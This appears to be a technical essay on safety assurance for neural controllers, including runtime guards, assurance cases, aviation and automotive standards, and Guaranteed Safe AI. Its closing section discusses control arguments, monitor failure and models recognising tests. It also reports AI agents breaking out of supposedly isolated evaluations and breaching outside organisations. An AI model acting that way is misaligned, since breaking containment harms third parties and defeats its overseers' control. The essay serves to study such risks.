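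The guard need not interfere with a sensible controller. A network that brakes at a steady 4 m/s² and aims to stop 2 m short of the obstacle never reaches the switching distance. But if engineers want the proof to cover wet roads, where braking may be only 4 m/s², the switching distance at 20 m/s rises from 33 m to 60 m, and the backup will often intervene unnecessarily on dry roads. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for mobile robots by constructing the safe region during operation to suit the current context. The system can also switch between several backup controllers, and it stayed safe in fault-injection tests. If the car used this method, its proof would also depend on recognising a wet road.

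In the traditional design, once the backup takes over, it stays in control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets control return to the neural controller, which is retrained during operation to correct the behaviour that caused the switch. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) checks the backup's safety during operation instead of verifying it in advance, so the backup can also be a neural network. In one of its case studies, F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoid collisions with each other, even though the networks sometimes give unsafe commands.

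The guard also depends on assumptions. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the decision module computes where the car could go over a short period and switches if this region overlaps with an obstacle or another vehicle's predicted path. The prediction assumes the other vehicle keeps its speed and direction. If that vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², after one second it is 4 m behind its predicted position.

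### When the guard depends on perception

The braking guard relies on a measured distance. If that distance comes from the camera network and the network overlooks a pedestrian, the decision module will not switch. Zheng and colleagues describe this as correct reasoning about an incorrect world model. If the network dangerously overlooks an obstacle once in 1,000 hours, the evidence again supports a failure probability no lower than about 10⁻³ per hour, however good the proof about the guard.

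Bloomfield and Rushby therefore distinguish guards that engineers can assure by conventional means from guards that depend on machine learning. An unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain part of the sky can have a conventional guard, because an ordinary navigation system can measure its position. A self-driving car could use radar and emergency braking as a conventional guard, but this would cover only some hazards. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that existing emergency braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. A guard that reacts to more hazards may also brake for harmless objects. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the architecture to faults in obstacle detection.

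Another option is to give the guard its own sensors and a separately trained network. The guard's task can also be simpler, since it can treat cyclists and pedestrians alike as objects to avoid. If each perception system fails in one situation in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both will fail together in one in 100 million. But suppose one situation in 100,000 is so hard to interpret that both systems fail. Joint failure is then at least a thousand times more likely than with independence, and a test of 10,000 random situations has only about a 10% chance of including such a case. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate full independence, though engineers can justify modest confidence in it. They cite a San Francisco accident in which a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a driverless taxi, and doubt that any test set would have included this.

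Having several sensors also helps only if the software combines them well. In the Tempe collision, the car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing her classification, partly because it kept changing which sensor it prioritized.

Engineers can also make perception easier by narrowing the operational design domain. A driverless shuttle on its own enclosed track does not need to recognise other traffic. For cars, Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing driving into small domains, each with its own conventional guard. In dense traffic, the guard could use radar and emergency braking. On a highway, it could look further ahead with cameras, interpret the images without machine learning and slow the car. The car must then reliably recognise which domain it is in. If it chooses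 the wrong guard in one of every 10,000 hours, engineers must add 10⁻⁴ to the bound.

The remaining option is to fall back to a safe state when perception becomes doubtful. A train can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and a car that stops in a freeway lane creates a new hazard. The car also has to detect that its perception is doubtful, which it may fail to do if the network misses something but still outputs high confidence.

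Nuclear power stations have several layers of protection, so they rarely need an emergency shutdown. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar arrangement for cars. For example, the main system might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while the simple backup would brake hard. An intermediate safety system with its own learned perception could treat the object as an unknown obstacle and change lanes early. If the main system needs correction once in 10 hours and the safety system handles 99% of these cases, the backup brakes hard only about once in 1,000 hours, which is rare enough for passengers to tolerate. The strong safety claim still depends on the conventional backup alone, so it covers only hazards that the backup can detect without machine learning.

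## How much an assurance case can rest on this evidence

In an assurance case, a proof usually supports one small claim. For the braking car, a verifier can prove, for example, that the network brakes whenever the hand-written rule does, at any speed up to 30 m/s. To conclude from this that the car does not hit a stationary obstacle, engineers have to support every other assumption the conclusion depends on, and each assumption becomes a claim of its own.

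### The claims around a proof

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) describes a way to organise these further claims. Engineers keep the safety argument separate from a second argument about how far anyone should trust it. The second argument covers the context of each claim, the quality of the evidence, and the inference from evidence to claim. For the braking network, it would include the following:

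- Context: the car uses the network only up to 30 m/s, and the sensor overstates the distance by at most 1 m. A speed limiter can enforce the first condition, and engineers need measurements for the second.
- Evidence: the proof is correct, and the weights that the verifier analysed are the ones that run in the car. A proof certificate supports the first claim, and a fingerprint of the network file supports the second.
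- Inference: a car that brakes at the threshold stops in time. The algebra shows this for 8 m/s² of braking, so engineers also need tests of tyres, brakes and roads.

Engineers can measure some of these doubts as frequencies. For example, a sensor may exceed its error limit in one hour out of 10,000. But a proof is either correct or not. Engineers who are 99% confident in a proof cannot treat the remaining 1% as one bad hour in 100, because an incorrect proof could affect every car in the fleet on the same day. Some methods combine such confidence values into a single score, but the paper warns that they depend on subjective judgement.

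The FAA-sponsored runway study by Paul and colleagues shows how these claims are divided among the parts of an aircraft. Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, send images to separate units, each containing an input filter and a neural network. Each network estimates the aircraft's offset and heading, and the flight management system combines the three results. A proof of robustness would support the claim that each network meets its requirements. The argument also assumes that engineers have separately verified the software that prepares the images, because an error in that software would give the network different inputs from the ones in the proof.

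Paul and colleagues accept that a network may give a wrong answer for an ordinary image unlike any in its training data, and that no requirement on the network can rule this out. They therefore require the flight management system to announce a failure when all three inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If a cycle lasts 0.1 seconds, an aircraft rolling at 60 m/s travels 60 m before the announcement.

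This check also depends on the networks making different errors. The example network had an average squared error of 2.7 to 3.7 on images taken in daylight or under cloud, but 15.7 on images taken at night. If darkness causes the same error in all three networks, their outputs will match on a wrong position and the system will give no warning. An assurance case would need separate evidence that such shared errors are rare enough.

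### A network that estimates remaining life

In a joint project called ForMuLA, which ended in 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried to fit proofs into a certification process. They used a deep neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. According to EASA, maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate, so the network controls nothing in flight.

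The network receives a window of recent measurements that indicate the bearing's condition. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024), engineers from the project turn requirements such as stability and monotonicity into mathematical properties. Let f(x) be the estimated remaining life and x₀ a window from the test data. Stability has the form

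if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every measurement i, then |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ

Small errors in the measurements should therefore change the estimate only slightly. Monotonicity requires that the estimated life not increase when a measurement such as vibration grows over the window in a way that indicates more wear. Ladner and colleagues describe the annual verification competition's version of this problem, which uses shifts of 5% to 20% from a given point and also includes input-output bounds on the estimate.

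Proving stability and monotonicity for every input would be too hard, so Kirov and colleagues replaced each global property with local ones around the points of the test set. They encoded these as linear conditions and checked them in two steps, one computing bounds to prove a property and one searching for counterexamples by simulation. They report that the numerical results confirm the approach is applicable, but they left evidence for inferring the global properties from the local ones to future work.

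If a verifier proves stability around all of 1,000 independent test windows, the 3/n bound gives 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of windows in use lack the property, provided that they come from the same distribution. This claim about future windows is statistical, even though each of the 1,000 results is a proof. If the windows overlap and come from only 20 bearings, the effective n may be closer to 20, and the bound rises to about 14%.

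Other objectives need different evidence. A network that always outputs 300 hours is stable and never raises its estimate as wear increases, so engineers still have to measure accuracy against bearings whose true life they know. The project used statistical methods to assess the quality of the data. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Cofer of Collins Aerospace also lists work that follows a proof about a trained network, such as showing that the implementation on the aircraft's hardware preserves the network's properties.

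Collins Aerospace reports that the project led EASA to clarify its guidance by splitting in two an objective on the stability of the learning algorithm and the trained model. EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs.

### What aviation and automotive bodies accept

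In late 2026, aviation still has no published industry standard for certifying learned components. EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, and its American counterpart SAE are jointly writing one, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), presented at a meeting with the FAA that August, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the document as a draft in October 2026, with a new target of 31 December. Supporting documents on use cases and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, are due in June 2027.

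EASA has gone furthest in setting out objectives. The second issue of its concept paper gives non-binding guidance for systems that assist people or work with them under human authority. A separate task, RMT.0742, is meant to turn this work into rules, and EASA expects it to draw on research into representative data, generalisation and robustness. In November 2025 the agency published a first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI for consultation. A manufacturer can use a proof to meet some of EASA's objectives, but still needs evidence about data, training, human oversight and the rest of the system.

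The FAA has taken a more case-by-case approach. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes systems whose weights stay fixed in service from those that keep learning. It favours starting with lower-risk uses and learning from concrete projects. Paul and colleagues note that it also recommends using existing standards where they fit. Their runway system would therefore have a "hybrid" certification, with new arguments for the networks and existing standards such as DO-178C for the conventional software. Their study is research and not FAA policy.

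Cofer suggested two starting points for approval. If a failure would have only minor effects, engineers could largely treat the network as a black box and test it against its requirements. For more critical uses, even at level A, he would allow simple networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, provided they had a full development process and a justification that unintended behaviour is absent. That justification could be a proof, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data. He excluded images and did not expect complex networks to meet these objectives yet. These limits are Cofer's, not a regulator's, but they match the evidence that verifiers work best on a few inputs with clear physical meanings.

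In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before reaching the broader agreement needed for a full international standard. It extends ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that perform inadequately without having a fault, such as a camera network that works as designed but misses a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to derive safety requirements for the learned component, justify the data and combine the evidence in an assurance argument. It does not require them to prove properties of the network, and following it does not by itself give a car legal approval.

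### Credit for the learned part, or a guard around it

These rules leave open how much an assurance case should rely on the learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two positions, which they call the trustworthiness and dependability perspectives. In the trustworthiness perspective, the case relies on the component because engineers have trained, tested, analysed and restricted it carefully. In the dependability perspective, the case relies on the component as little as possible and depends instead on simpler systems that guard against its failures. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the second, but regard the two as ends of a spectrum.

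The argument for guards is that they let engineers build a strong claim on weak assumptions about the network. With a conventional guard, engineers do not have to show that training has removed every fault. Critical industries have long handled commercial software of unknown quality in a similar way. Bloomfield and Rushby also complain that supporters of the other position often do not realistically assess how much harm a system could do.

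The argument for giving a learned component credit starts with the hazards that no conventional guard can recognise, because engineers have to rely on the component for those anyway. A proof can also justify credit in some cases. If engineers can prove that a small network gives a safe command for every combination of speed and distance, they have better evidence about the network than testing alone provides, and they may need no guard against its commands. This argument is much weaker for a camera network, because the available proofs cover only tiny changes to individual images.

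Even limited credit can make the guard's task much easier. Suppose a dangerous failure must occur at most once in 10⁹ hours. If engineers give the network no credit, they have to assume that it could need correction in any hour, and the guard may then fail on at most one demand in 10⁹, counting one demand per hour. Now suppose they can show that the network needs correction at most once in 10,000 hours. The guard may then fail on one demand in 100,000, because

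10⁻⁴ per hour × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

By the 3/n bound, about 30,000 failure-free hours would support the claim about the network. A test fleet can log that many hours, but not 3 billion. The calculation requires measuring the guard's failure rate in the situations where the network fails, so 10⁻⁵ is the wrong rate if fog blinds both the network and the guard.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

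Neither position is easy to apply to a general-purpose system such as a large language model, which has no single task and so no obvious list of hazards. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose to give even very capable AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. The 17 authors include Seshia, Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex, and Szegedy, who helped discover adversarial examples. Their proposal has three parts:

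1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The proof may allow a small probability of failure. If M is the set of world models that experts consider possible, the guarantee could take the form

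for every m in M, P(the system violates the specification in m) ≤ ε

The braking car's proof is a small example. Its world model is the set of equations for the car, its specification is that the gap stays above zero, and a verifier proves that the specification holds under those equations. The proof covers the real car only if the real road behaves like some model in M. For a general-purpose system, the world model, specification and verifier are each far harder to supply.

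The third part looks more feasible if the verifier checks each output of the AI system instead of analysing the whole system. The National Academies judge that existing methods cannot scale to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for many uses. But if a language model proposes a schedule of brake commands for the next five seconds, a simple program can calculate the resulting gap in the world model and reject the schedule if the gap reaches zero. Like the guard on the braking car, this check works whatever the language model's weights are, provided that the model cannot bypass it.

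This moves the difficulty to the other two parts. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model does not have to describe everything. It can be coarse if it errs on the side of caution, it can represent uncertainty explicitly, and AI systems can help people build it. But caution can make a system less useful, as the braking car shows. At 20 m/s on a dry road, the car has to start braking 30 m from an obstacle. If M also includes ice that allows only 1 m/s² of braking, the distance rises to 205 m, and the car is hardly usable in a city on a dry day unless it can detect whether the road is dry or icy.

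Such a reply is harder to accept when people are part of the world being modelled. To predict whether a chatbot's answer to a chemistry question leads to harm, the model has to describe what readers might do with the answer. If the model lets readers do anything, almost every useful answer could contribute to harm, so only a chatbot that refuses to answer passes. If it excludes malicious readers, the guarantee does not cover the people who cause most concern. Dickson (2024) makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols but not about the physical world, and that the most serious threats from AI involve systems too complex to model, such as human biology.

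The specification has a similar problem. "Do no harm" has no agreed mathematical definition, and the same protein design may help develop either a vaccine or a weapon. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a useful specification need not capture all human values. For a limited task, it can rule out particular outcomes, such as an overloaded power line. This answer is convincing where experts already agree on the limits, as they do for electrical equipment, but it doesn't show how to write a specification for an assistant that writes software, gives advice and operates other programs.

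Some later work has concentrated on bounded tasks. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, initially led by Dalrymple, with possible uses such as balancing electricity grids. Zheng and colleagues propose a related design for robots and vehicles, in which a foundation model turns sensor data into an explicit description of objects and their positions, and conventional tools reason about that description and check proposed actions. They warn against treating the description as certain, because sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions can make it wrong. The emergency-braking study described earlier, with one stationary obstacle in one simulated town, gives an idea of the present scale.

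Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals of this kind speculative. That seems fair for a general-purpose assistant in an open world. For a system that suggests schedules for a power grid, where engineers already have good models and agreed limits, such proposals are closer to established practice.

### Proofs written by AI

AI systems can now write long mathematical proofs that an interactive theorem prover such as Lean checks step by step. This removes one traditional objection to proof, the labor it requires. Klein and colleagues (2009) spent about 20 person-years verifying the 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system. If AI systems do most of this work, engineers can verify many more guards, monitors and backup controllers. They don't have to trust the system that wrote a proof, because the theorem prover accepts only valid steps.

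AI also speeds up the development of verifiers, as it did with Vibecheck. Better still, an AI system could write a conventional controller and its proof, and the car would run only that controller.

An AI prover cannot prove a false property. Many networks have counterexamples, which the prover can at most help find. Even when a property is true, its shortest proof may have to cover an enormous number of cases. The NP-completeness result for ReLU networks gives no reason to expect that every true safety property has a short proof, however capable the prover.

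The theorem also has to be stated correctly. Suppose an AI system writes a proof that the braking car never hits an obstacle, and the proof assumes both that the measured distance never exceeds the true distance and that the measured distance is always at least 1 m greater than the true distance. No car satisfies both assumptions, so the theorem is true of every controller, including one that never brakes, and Lean would accept the proof. Engineers can catch this mistake by asking for one recorded drive that satisfies all the assumptions. That check would miss an assumption that the car brakes at 8 m/s², because every drive on a dry road satisfies it, though a drive on a wet road may not.

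Zheng and colleagues therefore treat foundation models as tools for drafting specifications, not for judging whether they are right. They want engineers to check that a generated specification can be satisfied, traces back to a system requirement, and agrees with observed behaviour. The last two checks require people who know what the system is for and data about how it behaves. An AI system may help with these too, for example by suggesting conditions the engineers forgot, but Lean cannot verify that the suggestions are complete.

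### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to write arguments that resemble assurance cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The arguments from control and trustworthiness correspond closely to Bloomfield and Rushby's two positions.

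An argument from inability is the simplest, but it stops holding as models improve. It also depends on tests that bring out everything a model can do, and it is hard to show that they do if the model can recognise a test. Control is closer to a conventional guard, except that the monitor is often another language model, which may fail in the same cases as the model it monitors.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) uses more than one of these arguments. It concludes that there is a very low but not negligible risk of the model misusing its access within an organisation in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. The company bases this conclusion on tests of the model's behaviour, limits on its ability to act undetected, and safeguards such as monitoring. The report does not offer a proof about the network or a failure rate that an engineer could compare with 10⁻⁹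 per hour. Because the conclusion is a judgement by the company that built the model, how far an assurance case can rely on it depends largely on whether outsiders can examine the evidence.

Assumptions about the tests themselves can also fail. In 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during cyber evaluations that were supposed to be isolated from real systems. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations that were also supposed to be isolated.

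For systems without a clear specification, Bloomfield and Rushby put more weight on resilience, the ability to recover from failures and adapt. This suits a chatbot whose mistakes people can notice and correct, but not a system whose first serious failure could be irreversible. For systems of the second kind, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the same techniques to detect early warnings and near misses, so that people can impose controls before development or deployment reaches a critical stage.
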